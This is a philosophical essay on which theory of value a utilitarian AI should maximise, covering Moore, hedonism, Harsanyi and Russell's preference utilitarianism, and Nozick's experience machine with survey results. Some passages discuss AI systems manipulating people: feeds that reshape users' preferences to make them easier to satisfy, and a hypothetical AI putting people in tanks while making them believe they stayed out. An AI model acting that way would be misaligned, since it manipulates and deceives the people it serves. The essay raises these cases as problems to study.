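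Moore uses Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to show that the awareness and the emotion are both needed. The right emotion would have little worth if the listener was not conscious of any notes or melody. A listener who heard every note but missed the relations between them that make up the melodies and harmonies would not be hearing anything beautiful. The emotion must also fit the object, since different feelings suit different kinds of beauty.

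People can see beauty where there is none in two ways. In an error of judgement, a person attributes to an object beautiful qualities that it doesn't have, as when she is moved by a sunset that is really a projection on a wall. She is wrong about a fact, but the colours she admires are beautiful. Moore thought that her state is still a great good, though a smaller one than if she had been right. In an error of taste, she sees the object accurately but admires something ugly in it. Moore thought that this state has no value beyond whatever the emotion has alone, and that it is usually a considerable evil.

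He ranked these states of mind by what the person believes, assuming that the beauty and the emotion are the same throughout.

| What the person believes | Does the object exist? | Example | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Yes | Enjoying a real landscape | Best |
| Nothing either way | Makes no difference | Enjoying a painted landscape | Middle |
| That it exists | No | Loving someone for qualities they lack | Worst, but still a great good |

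To test whether truth matters for its own sake, Moore imagined a person who spends eternity contemplating perfect scenery in the company of admirable people. None of it is real, but she never finds out. He judged this universe greatly inferior to one in which everything she believes in exists. He thought it was worse partly because it lacks the value of real people and scenery, but also simply because her belief is false.

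Moore would therefore rate a coffin of plain, dreamless bliss close to worthless, and a coffin with beautiful dreams below the same experiences in real life. A machine adding up his values might still build the second kind. If a dream were worth 60 and the real experience 100, and two dreams took the same resources as one real experience, the machine would choose the dreams, for a total of 120 instead of 100. It could also raise the value of each dream by telling the dreamer that it was only a dream, provided she enjoyed it as much, because Moore ranked imagination without belief above false belief.

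Moore thought that personal affection requires everything that the enjoyment of beauty requires, and that the person loved must also be good. He thought people rightly love each other largely for their capacity to appreciate beauty and other people, together with the looks, words and actions that express it. He called the love of love "far the most valuable good we know". Affection is better when each person is what the other believes them to be, so a machine could not supply this good by pretending to be a friend.

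### Wholes and their parts

Moore calls a whole of this kind an organic unity. Its value is neither equal nor proportional to the sum of the values of its parts. Chapter 1 of *Principia Ethica*, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, introduces the idea as a difficulty of principle in comparing the intrinsic value of different things. The numbers below are invented, but their order follows Moore's judgements.

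| State of mind | Value |
|---|---|
| The emotion alone | 1 |
| Awareness of beautiful qualities alone | 1 |
| The emotion joined to that awareness | 20 |
| The same, with a true belief that the object exists | 30 |
| The same emotion directed at something ugly | −15 |

The emotion and the awareness are worth 2 if a machine adds them separately, but 20 together. The remaining 18 belong to neither part and arise only from the combination. Moore wrote this as a sum of its own:

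value on the whole = value of the combination + values of the parts

Pleasure behaves like the emotion in the table. *The Ideal* holds that pleasure has little value alone, adds a great deal to a state that is already good, and makes an evil state worse. The more a cruel person delights in someone's pain, the worse that person's state is. Intense pain is different because merely being conscious of it is a great evil, whatever else accompanies it. Bentham's sum treats pleasure and pain as symmetrical, but Moore's theory does not, so a machine following Moore would work harder to prevent agony than to produce bliss. Moore saw that this made his theory less tidy and replied that nobody had a right to expect ethics to be symmetrical.

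Adding a second evil can also make the whole less bad. Suppose a man's wickedness is worth −10 and the pain of punishing him −4, but the fact that the pain falls on a wicked person is worth 6. The total is −8, which is better than leaving him unpunished at −10. Moore accepted that it may therefore be worth creating a second evil where one already exists, provided the pain is not too intense. A machine that maximised his values would have a reason to hurt wicked people even if this deterred nobody and no one ever heard of it. Most utilitarians would count that against the theory.

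Moore did not extend this reasoning to suffering in general. Compassion is admirable and needs something to pity, but he thought real suffering always outweighs the good of pitying it. Tragedy on the stage lets people feel compassion without anyone suffering.

Moore returned to the subject in *Ethics* (1912), where he tried to explain why hedonism is tempting. Suppose that nothing is good unless it contains some pleasure. Then a good experience would be worth nothing without its pleasure. It seems to follow that all the experience's value was in the pleasure. Moore replied that this inference assumes the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts, which no law of arithmetic requires.

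The book's main example compares a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery with a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*. If the two are equally pleased, a hedonist has to say that their states of mind are equally worth having. Moore found this incredible, but admitted he could not prove it wrong to someone who had thought it through and still believed it.

He had changed his mind on some points since 1903. He now thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained both a feeling and some other form of consciousness, so he no longer gave even negligible value to a beautiful world that nobody sees. He had earlier thought that pleasure alone might have slight value, but now it seemed to him to have none, however intense. He kept the principle about wholes and parts. He did not repeat the claim that affection and beauty are the greatest goods, saying only that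 good things are immensely various and that he had no space to classify them.

### What hedonists reply

Hedonists can explain the preference for *King Lear* by its usual effects. People who enjoy great plays tend to keep finding pleasure in them, while people who enjoy smashing plates leave a mess for others to clean up. Hewitt argues that people easily mistake the good or bad things they associate with a pleasure for part of the pleasure itself. Moore told his readers to set all effects aside, but they may not be able to. This weakens each of his individual examples, but does less to weaken his general comparison of two worlds with exactly equal pleasure, only one of which also contains love, knowledge and beauty. Few people are indifferent between these worlds, as a hedonist has to be.

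Moore's best-known argument against hedonism, the open question argument, is that if "good" just meant "pleasant", it would be pointless to ask whether something pleasant is good, yet the question makes sense. Rawlette replies that it makes sense because "good" has several meanings. Something pleasant may have bad effects, or be bad overall. But if someone said that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, she would suspect that they meant something different by "pleasant" than the rest of us do.

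This is a fair answer to Moore, but it isn't enough to establish hedonism. Someone who thinks that pleasure is always good in one respect would also find it absurd to call pleasure "bad in every way", and could still hold that knowledge and love are good too. Rawlette needs "intrinsically good" to mean only "pleasant", but a reader who thinks that *King Lear* is worth more than broken crockery seems to be using the phrase more broadly without misusing it.

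The two sides disagree most sharply about pleasure in cruelty. Rawlette holds that if a torturer's pleasure feels as good as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird, it has the same intrinsic value. On this view, the disposition to enjoy torture is terrible because of the harm it does to everyone else. Moore had already imagined a universe of minds wholly occupied with cruelty. He thought their state would be equally odious if the pain they enjoyed was purely imaginary and they harmed no one, and he judged such a universe far worse than nothing at all. A hedonist has to call it good, because its inhabitants feel great pleasure and hurt no one.

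A machine could face a milder version of this choice if a sadist asked for realistic simulations of torture without any victim. If these didn't affect how he treated people, a machine that added up pleasure would supply them, while a machine that followed Moore would refuse even if the sadist had nothing else to enjoy. The hedonist can fairly object that Moore is condemning a man for private fantasies based on an intuition. Most people probably share that intuition, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than the feeling of a burnt hand is for the badness of pain.

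### What a machine would need

To maximise pleasure minus pain, a machine has to estimate how good or bad people's experiences feel. This is already difficult, and Moore's ideal utilitarianism requires much more information.

A utilitarian AI that counted mental states of intrinsic worth would have to judge which objects are beautiful. Moore defined a thing as beautiful if admiring contemplation of it is good in itself, so a machine could not identify beauty simply by recording what excites people. He also denied that beauty has any single criterion, so programmers could not give the machine a list of features to look for. His best practical suggestion, in *The Ideal*, is that anything a considerable number of people think beautiful probably has some beautiful quality, and that most disagreements arise because people attend to different qualities of the same thing. A machine trained on many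 people's judgements could rely on this, but it would also learn any errors of taste that most of them shared, and under Moore's theory it would have no independent way to find those errors.

The machine would also need access to what people feel and believe. Two visitors may stand in front of a painting for five minutes, one absorbed in its beauty and the other waiting for a friend. Even if the machine could read their feelings, it would still have to know which qualities each had noticed, what each believed about the painting and whether those beliefs were true. Collecting this information would require very intrusive surveillance, and a theory that gives freedom no value in itself offers only indirect reasons against such surveillance.

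Finally, the machine would need a value for each whole. It could not value awareness, emotion, belief and pleasure separately and add the results, because the same emotion may have great value with one object and negative value with another. Twenty elements that may each be present or absent can form 1,048,576 combinations, even ignoring differences in strength, and no one could judge them all. The machine would have to generalise from a sample, and Moore gives little reason to think that the other cases would follow a rule.

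The values would also have to be numbers, but Moore gives only comparisons such as "greatly inferior". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles would not provide the numbers, because a person may prefer the less valuable state of mind, and in Moore's theory her preference is not evidence of that state's worth. The designers could use their own choices between gambles instead, but then their tastes would become the standard for everyone.

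Affection is also hard to count. The value of a friendship belongs to a whole that includes both friends, so a machine that assigns a utility to each person must decide how to divide that value between them without counting it twice. This is one example of a broader conflict between organic unity and adding up utility person by person.

### Lists of goods

Few philosophers now defend the claim that affection and beauty far surpass everything else, but Moore's idea that several things are good in themselves has lasted. Hastings Rashdall, who named ideal utilitarianism in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), gave more weight to moral virtue than Moore did. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the distribution of pleasure in proportion to virtue as intrinsic goods. The last of these is a value that belongs to a whole, of the kind Moore had described.

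Derek Parfit gave the modern version its usual name, the objective list theory, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Theories of this kind hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit distinguished them from theories on which a life goes well because of its pleasures or its fulfilled desires. He suggested that the good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. His possible bad things included being deceived and taking aesthetic pleasure in what is ugly, which is Moore's error of taste.

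Objective list theories, unlike Moore's, are about what is good *for* someone. Moore thought that a thing was simply good or not, and that calling it "my good" added only that I had it. The newer theories suit a utilitarian machine better, since utility also concerns what is good for a particular person. They also let designers include goods that Moore left out, such as freedom.

To maximise a list of goods, a machine also needs a weight for each one. John Finnis, whose *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) names seven basic goods, including knowledge, play, friendship and aesthetic experience, denies that they can be weighted. Like Berlin, he thinks such goods are incommensurable, and he holds that none is more fundamental than the rest. A designer who disagreed would have to decide how much friendship a given amount of knowledge is worth, then apply that decision to people who would have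 decided differently.

Parfit suggested combining a list of goods with pleasure and desire. Perhaps knowledge or beauty is worth little to someone who takes no pleasure in it, and pleasure is worth little when its object is worthless, but the two together are worth a great deal. This is another organic unity, and the person's own attitude is one of its parts. A machine following this view would not force poetry on people who were bored by it, but it might still try to change what bored them. Harsanyi objected to Moore's theory more fundamentally, because he thought people's own preferences should decide what went into the sum.

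## Counting satisfied preferences

Harsanyi set out his alternative to Moore in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). Pleasure, friendship and beauty count in his sum only because people want them.

Harsanyi thought hedonism rested on outdated psychology. People who give a friend a present mainly want to please the friend, and people who work on a problem want to solve it, whatever they expect to feel afterwards. Some people may care only about pleasure, but he saw no reason for a moral theory to assume that everyone does.

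### Preference autonomy and true preferences

Harsanyi based his theory on preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own wants and preferences can be the ultimate test of what is good or bad for her. People sometimes want things that are bad for them, but Harsanyi thought this could only mean that their current wants conflict with their deeper preferences.

Harsanyi therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, and he wanted the sum to count the true ones. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine because she wrongly believes it contains something she is allergic to. Her manifest preference is to refuse it, but her true preference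 may be to take it.

A machine observes only behaviour, so it has to work out the true preferences behind it. *Human Compatible* gives the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. A machine that took that move at face value would conclude that he wanted to lose, even though he wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead. Today's methods are cruder. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), training on human feedback treats deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike.

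Some choices are hard to classify. Russell describes an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had people hold a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. A machine that added up pleasure and pain moment by moment would choose the shorter one for them, because the longer one contains the same discomfort plus more.

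Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst and last moments of an experience and largely ignore how long it lasted. Under Harsanyi's test, their choice is a mistake only if they would change it after learning this. Russell adds that nobody has to value an experience by summing its moments. A person may prefer one moment worth 40 and four worth nothing to five moments worth 10 each, although the second total is higher.

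### Harsanyi's objections to Moore

Moore's theory conflicts with preference autonomy because it can count a state of mind as good for someone who does not want it. This conflict will trouble only people who already accept the principle, but Harsanyi also raised four objections that do not depend on it.

Harsanyi wrote that people certainly do not live only for mental states of intrinsic worth. This is true, but Moore never claimed they did. Moore had criticised Mill for inferring what is desirable from what people desire, so evidence about what people desire cannot refute Moore.

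Harsanyi added that if people do not live for such states, it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they should. Moore admitted that he had no proof when he compared *King Lear* with broken crockery. Harsanyi had no proof of preference autonomy either, since it is also a moral principle. The objection has more force against a machine than against a philosopher, because a machine that overrides what people want needs a better justification than "this is good in itself", even if that claim is true.

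Harsanyi also objected that the criteria for telling these states of mind from others were extremely unclear. For a designer, this is his best objection, because Moore's method of isolation gives no way to settle disagreements about which states qualify. True preferences are also hard to establish, because nobody reasons perfectly or knows all the relevant facts. But a machine can partly test a guess about someone's true preferences by giving her the facts and seeing whether she changes her mind.

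Moore held that goodness is a "non-natural quality", a simple property that science cannot detect. Harsanyi dismissed this as an old-fashioned metaphysical assumption without any supporting evidence. His objection weakens Moore's account of what goodness is, but not necessarily his view of which things are good, since someone could value affection and beauty without believing in non-natural qualities. Harsanyi also relied on an untestable assumption himself, because he held that people can compare one another's satisfactions only by assuming that human minds are alike in ways no observation can confirm.

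### Russell's rule for designers

Russell makes preference autonomy a rule for engineers. His first principle is that the machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences, and he says AI researchers should "definitely not be in the business of deciding" what those preferences ought to be.

He defines a person's preference by imagining that she could watch two films of her possible future lives, each detailed enough to amount to a virtual experience, and say which she preferred. Preferences in this sense cover everything she might care about, however far in the future. A school leaver's choice between "librarian" and "coal miner" is only weak evidence of these preferences, because neither label describes a whole life.

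A machine can learn preferences from behaviour without copying the behaviour. Russell imagines an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that watched him would learn that he badly wants his children to succeed and, instead of learning to take bribes, would look for ways to help him that harm nobody.

People also have preferences about how an outcome comes about. Harriet wants the exultation of climbing Everest by her own effort, so Russell's robot does not carry her up. The robot might make sure she has proper training and equipment, and stay nearby in case of an accident, but it might also have to accept her right to risk her life.

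Suppose Harriet's utility is 1 for reaching the summit on foot, 0.6 for turning back, 0.5 for staying at home, 0.4 for a lift to the top and 0 for dying on the mountain.

| What the robot does | What may happen | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Carries her to the top | She arrives for certain | 0.40 |
| Persuades her to stay at home | She stays for certain | 0.50 |
| Leaves her to climb unaided | 50% summit, 45% turns back, 5% dies | 0.77 |
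| Trains and equips her first | 60% summit, 38% turns back, 2% dies | 0.83 |

The robot trains and equips the climber, although this leaves her with a 2% chance of dying. If its designers had defined her utility as just standing on the summit, it would have carried her there.

This feature lets a preference utilitarian accommodate many of Moore's organic unities. Harriet's preferences are about the whole climb, so the robot does not have to value the summit and the effort separately and then add them. But the whole counts in the sum only because she cares about it.

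### How beauty enters the sum

Beauty counts for as much as people care about it, and they may care about it for someone else's sake. Russell models concern for others with a "caring factor". Alice's utility is her own well-being plus her caring factor, *c*ₐ, times Bob's well-being, and Bob's utility works the same way with his factor, *c*ᵦ. If W stands for well-being, the sum of their utilities is:

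(1 + *c*ᵦ) × Wₐ + (1 + *c*ₐ) × Wᵦ

Suppose a council is deciding whether to keep a wood. The wood adds 10 to Bob's well-being because he finds it beautiful. It adds nothing to Alice's because trees bore her, but her caring factor for Bob is 0.5. Keeping the wood therefore adds 10 to his utility and 5 to hers, for a total of 15. If Bob stopped caring about the wood, both figures would fall to zero, even if the wood were just as beautiful.

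The formula also gives extra weight to people whom others love. If Bob's caring factor is 0.5 and Alice's is zero, the machine weights her well-being at 1.5 and his at 1. If well-being is the logarithm of a person's resources and there are 100 units to share, it gives Alice 60 and Bob 40. Russell acknowledges that this may look grossly unfair, since Bob gets less because he is nicer. He replies that Bob would be at peace with the outcome and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself, as a father might if Alice were his newborn daughter. With these figures, however, an equal split would raise Bob's utility from about 5.74 to 5.87, so he would welcome a transfer. The machine gives Alice more than Bob would choose to give her because it counts her well-being as part of both her utility and his.

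### Preferences shaped by deprivation

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the practice of basing AI on preferences. One reason it gives, drawn from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them.

Suppose a girl lives in a village that has never sent girls to school, and she gives schooling a utility of only 2. A boy in a rich town, who has always had the latest laptop, gives a new one a utility of 6. A machine that maximises total utility and can afford only one of these would buy the laptop. Adding up utilities in this way favours people who expect a lot over those who have learned to expect little.

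Harsanyi could answer that the machine should count the girl's true preferences. If she undervalues school because she has heard that girls cannot learn mathematics, correcting the mistake may raise her 2 to a 9. Russell similarly distinguishes updating a preference, which means finding out what one already likes, from changing it. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, and he would find out which group he belongs to by tasting it.

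Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It fails if hardship has altered what the girl cares about as well as what she believes. She may understand exactly what school offers and still not want it. Her present preferences are then as well informed as the ones she would have had elsewhere, so better information does not help the machine choose between them.

A more promising reply uses what Russell calls preference-neutral processes, which are experiences such as travel, debate or hard thinking that may change people's preferences without steering them in a particular direction. He suggests that every high-school student might live for a few months in at least two other cultures. A machine could offer the girl a term at school and then ask her what she wants. Someone still has to decide which experiences to offer, and Russell admits that people may strongly disagree about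 which are neutral. But the girl makes the final decision. A machine that treated school as good for her whatever she said would also override people who are content for reasons that outsiders do not understand.

### Preferences that the machine can change

A machine may have its own incentive to change people's preferences, because people are easier to satisfy if they want what is easy to supply. Russell thinks social media algorithms already do this. Designers build them to maximise clicks, and an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more predictable. He suggests that it may do so by pushing them towards extreme political views, since people with such views tend to click more predictably.

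Suppose a viewer gives an evening of documentaries a utility of 7 and an evening of angry clips a utility of 2. A machine gradually changes her tastes until she gives the clips a 9, and then shows her nothing else. Her utility has risen from 7 to 9 by her new preferences but fallen from 7 to 2 by her old ones. The instruction to maximise the sum of utilities does not specify which set of preferences to use.

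Doctors face the same problem, because patients often change their minds dramatically about end-of-life care once they are seriously ill. Russell also gives the example of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could safely hear the Sirens. He wanted them to follow the preferences he had before the song and ignore those he would have during it.

Designers cannot forbid machines from ever changing people's preferences, because any useful robot changes its owner's experiences, and experiences change what people want. Russell suggests that machines could learn which kinds of preference change people find acceptable. The viewer might welcome changes that come from seeing the world but object to those that come from a feed designed to hold her attention. However, a machine might influence these second-order preferences too, until she no longer minded the feed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues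 warn that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

Russell also hesitates over "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented that lead more people to choose well. Each nudge relies on some definition of a better life, which seems to him to go against preference autonomy. He prefers aids that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions. He finds it tempting to use machines to make people more altruistic and less envious, but urges extreme caution.

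*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while they interact with AI systems. A system whose only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express therefore has no way to distinguish respecting their agency from shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses the Dynamic Reward MDP, a mathematical framework that explicitly represents how preferences change and how an AI influences them. Such a model could show both figures for the viewer's evening, but the designers would still have to choose between them. The paper also cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should mainly concern how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences.

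This seems better than looking for the one correct set of preferences, since people can often agree that a method of persuasion is unfair without agreeing on what anyone should want. But *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that current methods of fine-tuning language models still treat preferences as if they were uniform and never changed.

### Preferences about other people's lives

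People also have preferences about things that never affect them. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting him to recover. Much later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured without Parfit ever hearing of it. If utility is the satisfaction of all a person's preferences, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe.

Counting such preferences also favours popular people. If 100 admirers each have a caring factor of 0.1 towards a musician, the machine gives the musician's well-being a weight of 11, compared with 1 for someone nobody knows.

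In a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), the philosopher John Broome considers a narrower rule that counts only the preferences a person would have on her own behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, including morality. Under the narrower rule, the musician and the unknown person both have a weight of 1, and keeping the wood adds 10 instead of 15.

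Russell's machine gives no separate weight to animals and counts their well-being only because people care about it. Under the narrower rule, which ignores everything that people want for others, the machine would also ignore animals that nobody uses or enjoys watching, even if millions of people wanted them to live well.

The rule also has to define what belongs to a person's own life. If that includes only what she experiences, she loses nothing when a friend secretly despises her, as long as the friend pretends well. Most people want real friends, so the machine should probably count some facts they never discover. A mother's wish for her child to do well after the mother's death is harder to classify, because it concerns both their lives.

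### Whether an outside standard returns

Harsanyi claimed that he could separate rational wants from irrational ones using only the person's own preferences as the standard. Broome explains why this is difficult. What you would want for yourself if you were calm may not suit you as you are now. A quiet cup of coffee might be good for you when you are calm, but now you need a stiff drink. The calm, informed version of you therefore has to choose on behalf of the present one.

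She must not choose by asking which drink would be better for you, because preference utilitarianism requires her preference to determine your good. She has to picture both alternatives accurately and simply find that she prefers one. Broome does not think this is the most plausible account of how people think, but he argues that preference utilitarians have to rely on it.

In Harsanyi's defence, his conditions mostly limit how people reach their preferences, not what they may prefer. Someone who knows poetry well and still prefers darts would have that preference counted, though Moore would not let it settle the matter. His requirement that people be in a state of mind "most conducive to rational choice" is more open to abuse. Grief or love can cloud a person's judgement, but, as Russell notes, people's preferences also consist partly of emotions such as love. Designers who told a machine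 to discount emotional choices would have to decide which emotions count as interference, and their own values would influence that decision.

Harsanyi does apply an outside standard to malicious preferences. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, though he accepted that they may be a person's true preferences. Suppose ten people would each gain 3 from watching someone suffer, and the victim would lose 20. Adding everything up gives a net gain of 10, but Harsanyi would count only the victim's loss. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite.

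The argument is appealing, but it concerns what people owe one another and does not show that the ten spectators would gain nothing. Preference autonomy can still determine what is good for each of them, but a machine that excludes some of their preferences no longer maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, and someone other than the spectators has decided what to exclude. J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, would not have excluded these preferences. Harsanyi admired the philosopher Leonard Nelson's earlier proposal to count only "legitimate" interests, but noted that Nelson had given no clear criterion for them.

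Russell agrees with Harsanyi about sadism and says that designers may reasonably, with caution, bias machines against sadistic preferences. This is an exception to his rule that designers should not decide the content of preferences, and it is hard to keep small. Envy and pride are much more common than sadism, and he points out that mathematically they work in much the same way, because they also give another person's well-being a negative weight. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

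A machine may not be able to tell how much envy to leave out. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 towards Bob, but envy takes away 0.3 for each unit of his well-being. She behaves just like someone with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy. Keeping the wood adds 12 to the sum if the machine infers a caring factor of 0.2 from her behaviour, and 15 if it leaves out her envy. Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem, so ignoring them could have unintended effects.

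Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected negotiate and agree on, rather than maximise the satisfaction of preferences. A good assistant, for example, would admit that some choices have no clear best answer, and might refuse to harm others directly. Where people have not agreed, the system could follow norms that they would accept if they bargained. A preference utilitarian can reply that what people would accept depends on how much each of them stands to gain or lose, so negotiators still have to consider how strong people's preferences are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' best answer is that people are likely to find it far easier to agree on norms than on a single scale for everyone's preferences.

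*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that negotiation may endorse harmful values if the negotiators hold them. It calls for a non-negotiable "floor" that AI systems must not go below, with room for many different values above it, and acknowledges that this would rule out a vast array of preferences that people actually have. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice is also a floor, but a much lower one. He could accept a higher floor to protect people from one another, but one that also ruled out what informed adults want for themselves would be incompatible with preference autonomy.

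## Whether a state of mind can be worth having when nobody wants it

Suppose a city owns an empty plot and lets an AI system decide whether to build a warehouse, an arcade, a swimming pool or a concert hall there. The AI uses each of the four measures to estimate how much each building would add for all the residents together. Each column has its own unit, so the numbers can only be compared within a column.

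| Building | Wealth | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences | Mental states of intrinsic worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | **90** | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Arcade | 40 | **80** | 50 | 10 |
| Swimming pool | 30 | 60 | **70** | 30 |
| Concert hall | 20 | 30 | 40 | **90** |

A delivery company would pay more for the plot than anyone else, so the warehouse adds the most wealth. The arcade gives the most pleasure. Most residents would rather have the pool, even if swimming lengths is less fun than playing games, because they want to get fit and have their children learn to swim. Few of them care for orchestral music, but the people who came to the hall, some of them on free tickets, would spend more time absorbed in something beautiful than anywhere else. The 90 in the last column depends on their listening. A hall full of bored people would be worth almost nothing to Moore, because the states he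 valued include an emotion that suits the object.

Now suppose the city puts on a summer of free concerts and the residents come to love the music. The hall's score for satisfied preferences rises from 40 to 85. An AI that counted preferences would now build the hall, and so would one that counted mental states of intrinsic worth, but for different reasons. If the residents later lost interest in music, the first AI would build something else next time, while the second would try to revive their interest.

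These two measures conflict less often than their definitions suggest, because most people who have experienced friendship and music want some of both. Ignorance explains part of the remaining conflict. Before the concerts, the residents did not know what they were missing, so Harsanyi could say that their true preferences had already favoured the hall. The measures really conflict only when people know all the relevant facts and still do not want a supposedly valuable state, or still want something supposedly worthless. Two American philosophers, Robert Nozick and John Rawls, described cases that test whether this can happen.

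### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You would actually be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, you would not know you were there. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside.

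Nozick thought people would refuse, and he gave three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. He then imagined improved machines, including one that would first give you any character you wanted and one that would bring about in the world whatever results you would have produced. He found it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

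Nozick's target was hedonism, but a later version of his thought experiment, in *The Examined Life* (1989), also bears on preferences. It describes a man whose happiness depends on deceptions he never detects. His friends only pretend to admire his art, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would want this life for a child. A preference utilitarian can agree, because the man wants real admiration and love and does not get them. Nozick rejected this explanation and held that a connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it—that is why we desire it". On Harsanyi's view, by contrast, the connection is good for people because they want it.

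This difference matters in practice only for someone who wants to plug in. Suppose Vera has tried the machine for a week, understands exactly what it does, and asks the city's AI to keep her in it for life.

An AI that maximised wealth would sell a place in the experience machine to a woman who wanted one and could pay, but would refuse someone equally eager who could not. A hedonistic AI would plug her in if this increased total pleasure, and for the same reason would plug in neighbours who had said no. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a human hedonist who wanted to maximise everyone's happiness should stay outside while there were others to persuade. An AI that operated the machines could connect everyone without entering one itself.

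A preference utilitarian AI would give Vera her place in the tank and leave her neighbours alone. It would have to accept that she is better off there, although most people would think her life lacked something important. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a problem for theories based on desire, which philosophers usually regard as safe from Nozick's example because most people want to live in reality. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) also questions whether these theories are safe. Designers would also have to be careful about what counts as satisfying a preference. If it is enough that people believe they have what they want, the AI could put Vera's neighbours in tanks and make them believe they had stayed out.

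Moore held in *The Ideal* that a true belief can make the enjoyment of a lesser real object as valuable as the enjoyment of a far more beautiful imaginary one. An AI that followed him would usually keep Vera out, since it would refuse her whenever she could have a decent ordinary life. It might let her in if her real life would be nothing but misery. Refusing her would mean overruling an informed adult about her own life when her choice harmed nobody else.

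### What people choose

Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) tested whether people would refuse, which Nozick had not tested, by reversing the offer. De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along, then asked whether they would like to leave. One group was told nothing about their real lives, another was told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third was told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

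In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios. Some considered Nozick's original offer. Others advised a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) gave people recruited online a revised version in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality.

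In Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, online workers in the United States considered permanently entering a machine where life would be much more enjoyable than ordinary life. For another group, the scenario also included all their family and friends having already entered machines of their own.

| Experiment | People | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 | Stay in the machine or return to prison | 87% |
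| De Brigard (2010) | 24 | Stay in the machine or return to riches in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard (2010) | 24 | Stay in the machine or return to an undescribed life | 46% |
| Weijers (2014) | 79 | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers (2014) | 77 | Advise Boris, who would enjoy the machine far more | 55% |
| Cosker-Rowland (2017) | 81 | Advise Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 10% |
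| Weijers (2018) | 140 | Enter a machine permanently | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | 101 | Enter permanently after family and friends have done so | 68% |

De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should be just as keen to leave a machine they are already in. But 84% of Weijers's students refused to enter, while only about half of De Brigard's would leave for Monaco or for a life they knew nothing about. When De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay. The refusals Nozick expected may therefore come partly from attachment to a familiar life, whether or not it is real.

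The prison result is weaker evidence of this bias. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% who chose reality in that version, but participants were choosing between a pleasant simulation and a prison cell, so a wish for pleasure could explain why so few chose reality.

Cosker-Rowland notes that when people imagine they are already in the machine, status quo bias favours staying there, and half of De Brigard's students still chose Monaco. Weijers's results suggest that the bias is only part of the explanation. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in Boris's case than in Nozick's. Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Even if the last two changes worked only by reducing status quo bias, they would account for 24 of the 40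 points.

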